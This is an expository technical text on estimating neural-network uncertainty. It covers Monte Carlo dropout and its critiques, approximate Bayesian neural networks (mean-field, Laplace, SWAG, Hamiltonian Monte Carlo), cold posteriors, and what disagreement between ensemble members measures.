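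Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it hard for BatchEnsemble members to diverge. They admit that this cannot fully explain the problem, because Zamyatin and colleagues also found near-identical members in a plain network without convolutions. Network size and training time may matter too, since the original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and trained them several times as long as Zamyatin and colleagues did. Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting the disagreement between members alongside accuracy and calibration, which would show whether an efficient ensemble contains different networks or several copies of one.

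## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble needs a separate training run for every member. The method uses dropout, which many engineers already apply to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new ones.

Dropout normally operates only during training. For each example, the program randomly sets the outputs of some of the network's units to zero, dropping each unit with probability r, the dropout rate. It then measures the error of the thinned network, adjusts the weights and draws a new random pattern, or mask, for the next example. Because any unit may be missing, the units cannot rely too heavily on one another. After training, engineers usually switch dropout off and multiply the weights by 1 − r, which keeps the signals at the same average size.

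Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. The program runs the network T times on the same input, with a new mask each time, and averages the outputs. For a numerical prediction, the variance is

1/τ + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − m)²,

where ŷₜ is the output of run t, m is the average output and 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. The two terms are the aleatoric and epistemic parts, as for an ensemble, and for classification the T runs serve as the members in the disagreement score. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

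In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it 12 images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. For the two images labelled as 5s, the outputs varied widely across 100 runs. Gal and Ghahramani suggest consulting a person about such inputs.

They also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had them extrapolate well beyond the data. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With dropout on, the prediction was no better, but the spread across runs was much larger. The spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units but levelled off in those with tanh units, so the spread depends on the choice of unit as well as on the data.

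### The derivation

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the runs are approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. Their argument uses variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with the closest member q of some simpler family of distributions. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Finding the closest q is equivalent to minimising

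−E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where D is the training data and the average E is over weights w drawn from q. The first term is small when those weights predict the training outcomes well, and the second when q stays near the prior. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Let q be the distribution that dropout produces. Each layer has a matrix of adjustable weights, and with probability r all the weights leaving a unit become zero. A draw from q is then a network with a random mask.
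2. Estimate the first term using one random mask per training example. This gives the ordinary dropout training loss.
3. Assume a Gaussian prior. The second term is then roughly a constant plus a multiple of the squared weights, which matches weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers often use anyway.

On this account, training a network with dropout and weight decay also fits q, and each run with a new dropout mask samples from it.

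The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights, a dropout rate fixed in advance, and weight decay proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The approximation in the third step also needs wide layers. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each exact weight value with a very narrow bell curve, because the KL term becomes infinite as the width goes to zero. They set the width near the limit of a computer's precision, which makes the term a large constant that does not affect training. Even then, the derivation shows only that training looks for the best q in the dropout family, not that this q is close to the posterior.

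### Osband's objection

Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions need not shrink with more data, although epistemic uncertainty should.

The variance from Monte Carlo dropout can stay the same however much training data there is, as in a network with one weight w. Its input is always 1, so without dropout it outputs w. Suppose it trains on N measurements that average 1 and have noise of variance 1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, half the runs output w and half output 0. Changing w affects only the first half, so the squared error is smallest at w = 1. The runs then output 1 and 0 equally often, and their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for any N. (Their average of 0.5 is also wrong, but this bias becomes negligible in large networks.) With a flat prior, the exact posterior variance is 1/N. The two variances agree at N = 4, but at N = 100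 the dropout variance is 25 times too large.

A system that abstains unless the variance is below 0.1 starts answering after 11 measurements if it uses the exact posterior, but never answers if it uses dropout, however many labels it gets. With a threshold of 0.3, the dropout system would answer after a single measurement, when the exact variance is 1.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected a slip in Osband's calculation and extended it to a sum of K weights. If the data average ȳ, the dropout variance is

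K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K − Kr + r)².

The variance in this formula depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the prediction, but not on N or the noise in the data. A prediction of 10 therefore has 100 times the variance of a prediction of 1. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 data points. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the variance, while making the noise ten times larger raised it by only 16% to 31%, which they attributed to sampling error.

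A larger, nonlinear network trained on noisy data with a constant average behaved similarly. When the last layer had a bias term (an added constant that dropout leaves alone), training drove all the weights to zero and the bias alone produced the prediction, so the spread vanished. Without the bias term, the spread was constant and proportional to the dropout rate. Removing this one parameter therefore changed the estimated epistemic uncertainty from zero to nonzero on the same data.

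Osband and colleagues later proved a general version, which they admit is "somewhat contrived": copying every training example a thousand times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The proof keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation would weaken it as data accumulate. Weakening it would not fix the problem, because the one-weight example has no weight decay and its variance stays at 0.25.

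The objection is about the size of the spread, and dropout may still rank inputs usefully. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that disagreement scores from Monte Carlo dropout fell in a narrow range, which may be good enough for finding the input with the highest score, but not where the absolute values matter. Similarly, a system that defers its most uncertain tenth of cases needs only a ranking, while one that defers every case above a fixed threshold needs scores with meaningful absolute values.

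### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the dropout rate has to fall to zero as data accumulate, so they learn the rate during training. The KL term contains the entropy of the dropout masks, which is constant when the rate is fixed but matters when the rate can change. The entropy pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the masks are most random. The data push the rate down, because dropping units causes errors, and they do so more strongly as the dataset grows.

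Training adjusts a parameter by following the slope of the loss, but the loss has no usable slope for the dropout rate because each unit is either dropped or kept. Gal and colleagues therefore multiply each unit's output by a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or close to 1, that changes smoothly with the rate.

They tested this on points from a straight line with added noise, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. On road scenes, the method was slightly more accurate than a hand-tuned rate and brought the stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. It also avoids training a large network repeatedly to find a good rate.

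The spread now shrinks, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight example, the cost to minimise is Nr/2 minus the entropy of the mask (measured with natural logarithms), which gives a learned rate of

r = 1 / (1 + e^(N/2)).

After ten measurements, the learned dropout rate is 0.0067 and the dropout variance is 0.0066, while the exact posterior variance is 0.1. Learning the rate instead of fixing it has changed the network from underconfident to far too confident. This happens because q can put probability only on 0 and the fitted weight, so once the data rule out 0, q cannot represent uncertainty about whether the weight is 0.9 or 1.1. Larger networks have many more masks and need not behave this way, but Osband and colleagues point out that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

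*Rate-In* (2024) instead adjusts dropout rates at prediction time, according to how much information is lost when units are dropped. On synthetic data, it produced narrower and more stable intervals than a constant rate of 0.1.

### Whether dropout is Bayesian

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a fault in the derivation. Dropout puts all its probability on single points, each of which has probability zero under a Gaussian prior. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined, and so is the objective that variational inference is meant to minimise. Ghahramani had co-written the original proposal, and Hron had co-written *Concrete Dropout*.

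Gal and Ghahramani got around this by using narrow bell curves, and Gal's doctoral thesis did so by restricting the weights to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same objective after subtracting a term that grows without limit. They call this objective the quasi-KL divergence. Its slopes match those of the existing dropout loss, so engineers can keep training as before. But the quasi-KL is not a true measure of distance between distributions, and its value is an unreliable guide for choosing the prior. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people have to set the prior by trial and error.

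Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies outputs by normally distributed noise, has a worse problem. Its usual prior has infinite total probability, and with ordinary networks the posterior generally does not exist. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), an earlier version of this work, concludes that the Bayesian account cannot explain the method's good results.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) compared dropout with a posterior they could compute exactly. Dropout sets a random subset of the fitted weights to zero, so with ten weights it could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of their model. None of these matched the true weights, so dropout gave the true weights probability zero. The exact posterior had a single peak, while dropout's distribution consisted of 1,024 separate points.

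The zero probability is a harsh test, since a deep ensemble also puts all its probability on a handful of networks and would fail it too. A better reason for doubt is that a single fitted network and the masks determine where every dropout version lies, whereas each member of a deep ensemble has its own training run. This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that dropout versions of a network make predictions close to the original's.

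Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest treating the masks as part of the model, with a prior under which each weight may be switched off. In this view, dropout fits the weights to the data but keeps drawing the masks from the prior, which explains Osband's objection. In the one-weight example, a hundred measurements near 1 make a weight of 0 very implausible, yet the masks still set it to 0 half the time because nothing updates them. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) also treats dropout as part of the model, and shows that this leaves the data-fit term of the training loss unchanged. Good predictions from a dropout network are therefore weak evidence that the spread of its predictions measures ignorance.

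### Cost and performance

Monte Carlo dropout remains popular mainly because it needs only one training run and one set of weights, and engineers can use it without retraining if a network already contains dropout layers. The repeated forward passes can run in parallel, although *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that on limited hardware they may have to run one after another, which slows prediction.

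*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) adds dropout layers to an existing network and uses a rate of 12.5%, chosen from a range of rates because it gave the highest accuracy. Choosing the rate this way is convenient, but the rate also sets the scale of the uncertainty estimates, and the most accurate rate may not produce a spread of predictions that matches the network's epistemic uncertainty.

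Gal and Ghahramani originally compared dropout with two other Bayesian approximations on ten regression datasets, and dropout gave the best probabilities on all ten. Blørstad and colleagues cite later studies, from 2019 and 2020, in which deep ensembles usually did better than dropout on out-of-distribution inputs. In their own regression tests on data like the training data, dropout's probabilities were as good as a deep ensemble's on the diabetes dataset but worse on California house prices.

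The same tests show the pattern Osband's objection predicts. On familiar California data, the variance due to disagreement was 0.013 for dropout and 0.001 for a deep ensemble. On the diabetes data, it was 0.027 for dropout, about as large as the estimated noise, and close to zero for the ensemble. The dropout runs still disagreed on inputs where independently trained networks had come to agree. Dropout can also show too little uncertainty. Foong and colleagues proved that a shallow dropout network can express only limited uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data.

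## Approximate Bayesian neural networks

Monte Carlo dropout began as a training technique and acquired its Bayesian justification later. Other methods start from Bayes' rule and look for an affordable way to apply it. They begin with a prior p(w) over the network's weights w, which the designer sets before training. Given training data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

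Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The prediction is the average of the networks' outputs over the posterior, which is the same average Wilson and Izmailov use to interpret deep ensembles. If the prior and the noise model are right, no other way of using the data predicts better on average, and the spread of the outputs reflects epistemic uncertainty.

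The exact posterior is hard to compute because it requires p(D), the average of p(D | w) over the prior on the weights. Linear regression with Gaussian noise has a formula for this average, but neural networks do not. Trying ten values for each weight would mean evaluating 10²⁰ networks for only 20 weights, and practical networks have millions of weights. Estimating the average from random draws from the prior is also impractical, because almost none of the draws would fit the data.

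An approximate method can fail because its approximation is far from the true posterior. It can also fail because the true posterior predicts badly, which happens when the prior or the model is wrong. More computation helps only with the first problem.

### The main approximations

The most common approximation, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, a standard way to train such a network. Each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). At each training step, the program draws a random number e for every weight from a standard bell curve, sets w = μ + σe, and adjusts μ and σ to reduce the loss. The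 loss has the same two terms as in the dropout derivation, one for fitting the data and one for staying near the prior. On handwritten digits, Blundell and colleagues got results comparable to dropout. The mean-field approximation cannot represent correlations between weights or any shape of posterior other than a single bell curve.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the trained weights and fits a bell curve whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature. In the one-weight example from the discussion of dropout, the curvature after N measurements is N, so the Laplace variance is 1/N, which is exact. For a network with a million weights, the full table of curvatures has a trillion entries, so engineers keep only part of it, often just the diagonal. Many versions also replace the network with a straight-line approximation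 around the trained weights, which makes the variance of a prediction easy to compute. The method ignores weights outside the region where training ended.

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) presents SWAG, which instead fits its bell curve to the weights the optimiser passes through during training. The optimiser keeps running with a modified learning rate while SWAG records these weights. Their average becomes the centre of the curve. The covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a few directions in which many weights moved together. SWAG therefore keeps some of the correlations that mean-field drops, but its curve still describes only one region.

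Last-layer methods go further and treat only the final layer as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that this is enough to correct a serious fault in ordinary ReLU classifiers, whose output can keep growing as an input moves away from the data, pushing confidence towards 100%. With uncertain weights, the standard deviation of the output grows too. If the mean and the standard deviation grow equally fast, about 84% of the sampled networks favour one class however far away the input is, so the averaged confidence levels off near 84%. The correction still depends on the earlier layers, which stay fixed. If those layers of the tank network detect only brightness, every version of the last layer will sort tanks by brightness.

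Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose low points are the probable weights. The program gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for numerical error. The accepted positions approach true samples from the posterior as the run grows longer. The method requires a lot of computation because each small step needs a pass through the whole training set.

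### What independence between weights costs

A mean-field approximation cannot represent correlations between weights. Suppose a regression's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and all 100 training inputs are (1, 1). The data determine the sum of the weights well but contain no information about their difference, so the weights have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior.

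| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), seen 100 times | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| (1, −1), never seen | 2.000 | 0.020 |

The mean-field approximation's certainty is half what it should be for the familiar input and about 100 times too high for the unfamiliar one. Because it gives both inputs the same variance, no variance threshold would make a system answer the first and abstain on the second.

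Mean-field variational inference can overestimate predictive variance, although statisticians have long described it as overconfident. For linear regression with the usual prior, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the mean-field variance is, on average, at least as large as the exact variance on inputs like the training data. This excess is linked to a shortfall elsewhere, because the ratio of the two variances averages 1 across the principal directions of the posterior.

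The excess can grow with the number of weights. If the example had 1,024 weights and 100 identical training inputs of length 1 with equal entries, the exact variance at that input would be 0.01 and the mean-field variance would be 0.91. Before any data, the variance would be 1. Odgers and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two small neural networks trained on a wavy curve. Both fitted it reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer was much less certain near the data than the one with 16.

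### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A model with data in two separate clusters should be less certain in the gap between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proved that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot always do this if they use mean-field or dropout approximations.

The proof for dropout is short. The network's output is a constant plus Σ wᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the hidden units are fixed functions and only the output weights wᵢ vary, independently of one another. The variance of the output is then

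Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)².

A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upward. Adding such curves together cannot produce a hump, so the variance between any two points is no higher than at the more uncertain of the two. A hump would require correlated weights, whose effects could cancel near the data but not in the gap between data points.

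The mean-field bound is looser and covers only certain lines, including lines through the origin with one cluster on each side. At any point on such a line that is closer to the origin than both clusters, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the clusters. If it is 0.01 at each cluster, it cannot exceed 0.02 there. These limits apply to every distribution that the two methods can represent, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot avoid them. When Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network, the variance rose markedly in the gap, so the approximation was at fault rather than the network or its prior.

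Deeper networks are less restricted. In *Liberty or Depth* (2020), Farquhar, Smith and Gal argue that adding layers makes up for the missing correlations. Suppose a, b and c are independent weights, and the network multiplies a by b along one path and a by c along another. The products ab and ac share a factor, so they can be correlated even though the weights are not. For networks without nonlinear units, Farquhar and colleagues prove that three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between any two entries of the product of the layers' weight matrices. They extend part of this result to networks with nonlinear units. They also prove that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any true posterior's predictions as closely as desired. In tests with deep convolutional networks, they find no significant difference between a version of SWAG that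 kept correlations and one that ignored them.

Foong and colleagues have a similar theorem, but it only shows that good settings exist. In their experiments, training did not reach them. Whatever the depth, mean-field and dropout networks were often overconfident between the clusters, with standard deviations ten times too small, and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. When they started from a network that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

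Farquhar and colleagues relied on classification benchmarks and comparisons between weight distributions, while Foong and colleagues compared the uncertainty of predictions with that of a near-exact posterior. The latter comparison is more relevant to abstention, although it comes from small regression problems.

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for choosing which examples to label, using a dataset about ship engines. Each model started with five labelled points and added 50 more, always taking the point with the highest variance. For comparison, they used an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference has a formula. The table gives the typical error after all the points were added, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

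| Method | Choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide | Highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact, infinitely wide | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | Highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | Highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
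| Dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, requesting labels for points the model was uncertain about cut the error by about two-thirds. With one hidden layer, the same strategy made mean-field inference six times worse than choosing points at random. It kept selecting points on the outside of the dataset and never requested labels for several clusters nearer the middle. Adding layers removed most of the harm, but the strategy still helped little.

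### How a near-exact posterior performs

If approximation were the only problem, a good enough sampler would solve it. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on practical networks, using 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The paper presents the method as a way to study the posterior that methods using less computation approximate, not as a practical method itself.

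The results supported the Bayesian approach on test data like the training data. On two image datasets and a set of film reviews, the sampled networks were more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks and gave the correct answers higher probability. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the sampler's than the mean-field predictions were. This is evidence from real classifiers for Wilson and Izmailov's interpretation of ensembles, although the ensemble's predictions still differed noticeably from the sampler's.

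The sampler was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting images from other datasets. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image received lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were of house numbers, this happened 88% of the time with the sampler and 85% with the ensemble, but a method designed for this task reached 99%.

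On corrupted photographs, the sampler did worse than every other method tested. When the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. On the most heavily pixelated images, the sampler's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

The sampler is not fully exact. Izmailov and colleagues compared three independent runs and found that they agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but had not explored the same regions of weight space. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the accuracy of the runs differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 25 percentage points.

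### Weights that the training data never test

A companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, explains the poor results. Covariate shift is dataset shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. The explanation is easiest to follow for handwritten digits, where the pixels in the corners are always black and have the value zero:

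1. During training, the network multiplies the weights attached to a corner pixel by zero, so they have no effect on any prediction.
2. The data therefore contain no evidence about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior.
3. Each network sampled from the posterior has random values for them.
4. In use, noise gives the corner pixels values above zero. Each sampled network multiplies those values by its random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

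If noise raises 100 corner pixels to 0.5 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, each hidden unit receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5. Averaging over networks does not cancel these errors, as it would in a linear model, because ReLU units pass on positive values and block negative ones.

The same thing happens in any direction along which the training inputs never vary. If two pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Convolutional networks avoid the problem with individual corner pixels because they reuse the same weights across the image, but they still have it when the small patches they process have such a constant direction. Izmailov and colleagues found that noise, which breaks these regularities, did more damage than rotating or shifting the image, which mostly preserves them. With one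 prior, a convolutional network fell to random guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

Ordinary training avoids this problem because weight decay pulls unhelpful weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corner pixels. Deep ensembles consist of networks trained this way, and SWAG and dropout also stay close to such a solution. Weight decay is essential because the unused weights would otherwise keep their random starting values.

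Ignoring a new feature is not always an advantage for a system that can abstain. Suppose one input is a warning light that was never on during training. Every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay will ignore the light, so it will not make them disagree when it comes on. Networks sampled from the exact posterior will react to it in different ways, as they should, because the data never showed what the light means. But their reactions will also differ for a harmless speck in the corner of an image of a digit. The KWIK learner in the road example also has no information about a new direction and outputs ⊥ there, while the Bayesian average still gives an answer that includes the effects of the random weights.

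Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights less freedom in directions where the inputs vary less. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights have the prior covariance

αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number. Along a direction that never varies, the prior variance is only ε, so the sampled weights stay close to zero. The resulting networks were competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images in two of the test settings. A convolutional network for digits improved little until the researchers added a second prior that constrained the sum of the weights. Even then, some corruptions still favoured ordinary training. The new prior also builds in the assumption that unfamiliar directions do not matter, so it would silence the warning light along with the noise.

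### Cold posteriors

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that careful sampling from the posterior gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network. Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, improved the predictions. At T = 0.5, a setting of the weights that was four times as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering T concentrates the posterior on its most probable settings, which *Priors Matter* (2025) describes as deliberately underestimating uncertainty. If the prior and model were right, this should not improve predictions on average.

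Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Data augmentation:** Engineers often train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image, which adds information that the standard formula does not count. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Later work by Nabarro and colleagues found that it can persist even when the model accounts for augmentation properly.
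- **Clean labels:** Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors assume far more noise in the labels than benchmark datasets contain. Cooling makes the model trust each label more.
- **Unsuitable priors:** Fortuin and colleagues found that priors better matched to a network's architecture can improve its predictions and change the strength of the effect.
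- **Poor approximation:** Odgers and colleagues show that cooling can help even when the prior and noise model are exactly right, because it corrects mean-field's excess variance near the data.

The last explanation implies that an engineer who picks the temperature by testing on familiar data may make the model even more overconfident on the inputs where it ought to abstain. In the two-weight example, a temperature of T multiplies the mean-field variance by T. Matching the exact variance requires T ≈ 0.5 at the familiar input and T = 101 at the unfamiliar one. Odgers and colleagues found the same tendency in regression on real datasets, where the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and often above 1 for out-of-distribution ones.

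*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares several approximations on three image datasets, with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The mean-field approximation did much better at lower temperatures even without data augmentation, so augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. The choice of prior family made almost no difference. Ensembles trained with a term that pushes their members apart, in either weights or predictions, gave the best results and were less sensitive to temperature.

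Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation and tuning the temperature before working on the prior. They base this advice on tests of four simple families of priors with fixed settings, scored on ordinary test images. It does not conflict with the finding about corner pixels, where a prior based on the input data helped but changing from a Gaussian to a heavier-tailed family did not.

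### Better priors and cheaper sampling

Researchers still pursue Bayesian deep learning despite these failures. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software package for Laplace approximations, cites Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) for the view that Bayesian modelling offers principled approaches to several open problems in deep learning. Its examples include reducing overconfidence, keeping networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones, and building existing knowledge into a model. The corner-pixel failure supports part of this view. Because a Bayesian network's assumptions are explicit, researchers could trace the failure to one of them, prove that it was the cause, and replace it.

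Choosing a good prior remains difficult because individual weights have no clear meaning, and simple priors on weights can imply strange beliefs about the functions a network computes. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses priors that favour networks with most weights near zero. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, instead learn the prior from a collection of related datasets. For each example in a dataset, helper networks produce made-up target values for every hidden layer. Each layer then becomes a linear regression, for which Bayes' rule has an exact formula. Training adjusts the prior and the helper networks together across all the datasets.

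A prior learned this way reflects how real tasks of that kind behave, but it has to be learned from a set of such tasks. If there are only a few, the prior can overfit them, so Rochussen and Fortuin let the designer fix part of it in advance. A learned prior would also have the same gaps as the datasets it came from. For example, if every image in those datasets had black corners, the prior would have no information about what to expect from an image with a lit corner.

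Sampling now takes much less computation than it did in 2021. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), Sommer and Rügamer argue that it is ready to replace the cruder approximations. The main advance is to train a deep ensemble first, then start a separate sampling run from each member to explore the region around it. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports that one such method ran up to ten times as fast as a leading sampler, with predictions at least as good. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the approach to use small batches of data, so that each step no longer needs the whole training set.

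Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. On a small regression problem, an ensemble needed 35 members, and more time, to match a single sampling run. For an image classifier with 11 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class was about 77% with sampling and about 74% with the ensemble. With a 22-million-weight model on another dataset, both methods reached 77% accuracy, but the mean probability was about 46% with sampling and about 37% with the ensemble.

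Most of the computational burden has moved from training to prediction. Each stored sample is a separate network that must be run on every new input, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can be up to 1,000 times as demanding as with an ordinary network, even when the samples run in parallel. They want researchers to find ways of compressing many samples into a few. They also concede that no realistic amount of computation can guarantee that a sampler has covered the posterior of a large network. Even a sampler that did cover it would give random values to the weights that the data don't constrain, unless the prior held them near zero.

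## What disagreement between networks measures

A single network already attaches a confidence to every answer. For a system that abstains, training several networks is worthwhile only if their disagreement carries information that one network's confidence lacks. Zamyatin and colleagues measured a rise in disagreement on strange inputs, but this does not show that disagreement carries such information. Each network may also have become less confident on those inputs, in which case one network's drop in confidence would have been enough warning.

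### Holding single-network uncertainty fixed

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two effects. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly:

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = diversity + average uncertainty of the single members.

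Diversity here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If four members give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the diversity is 0.48 and the average uncertainty of a single member is 0.02. If all four give 0.5, the diversity is 0 and the average uncertainty is 0.5. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern when they used entropy instead of variance, in which case diversity is the disagreement score.

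They trained five networks for each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and for each of three designs on ImageNet. They compared the networks' diversity on the original test images with their diversity on shifted images from the same classes. Some shifted images came from a fresh collection or a different source, and others had artificial damage such as blur or noise. Diversity was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found.

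The decisive comparison was between shifted and unshifted images with the same average single-member uncertainty. Diversity was almost the same for both, whereas a separate sign of unfamiliarity should have been higher for the shifted images at every level of uncertainty. The difference was about 1% in the main examples and small or statistically insignificant in most others. The exceptions, such as one design on images with heavy noise, followed no consistent pattern. Diversity had risen on the shifted datasets because they contained more images on which the members were individually unsure.

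Exact Bayesian inference behaves differently from ensembles. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior has a formula, to 25 points from one half of a line. The posterior variance was much higher in the empty half, even when they compared places with the same noise level. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from a posterior. This counts against using Wilson and Izmailov's Bayesian interpretation of ensembles to justify the size of the spread between members.

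The result has limits as an argument for using one network. The average single-member uncertainty is calculated from five networks, and any one of them gives only a rougher estimate of it. The comparison also concerns average diversity, so among images with equal single-member uncertainty, those the networks disagree on more may still be misclassified more often. Finally, every shifted image belonged to a class the networks knew, so the result doesn't cover unseen classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network.

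### Ensembles and larger networks

Diversity also measures how much averaging improves the predictions. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. On every image, the ensemble's Brier score equals the members' average score minus the diversity. For example, if four members give one of two answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, their average score is 0.98 whichever answer is right. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50, which is lower by the diversity of 0.48.

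Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had nearly the same overall Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer collection of similar photographs. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on one of the small networks. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer photographs, about as high as expected between two ensembles or two single networks of equal quality. High diversity among an ensemble's members therefore tends to occur on images where a larger network would also do better.

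In a comparison of hundreds of single networks and ensembles, a single network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, and mixing architectures did not raise their accuracy on shifted images above it.

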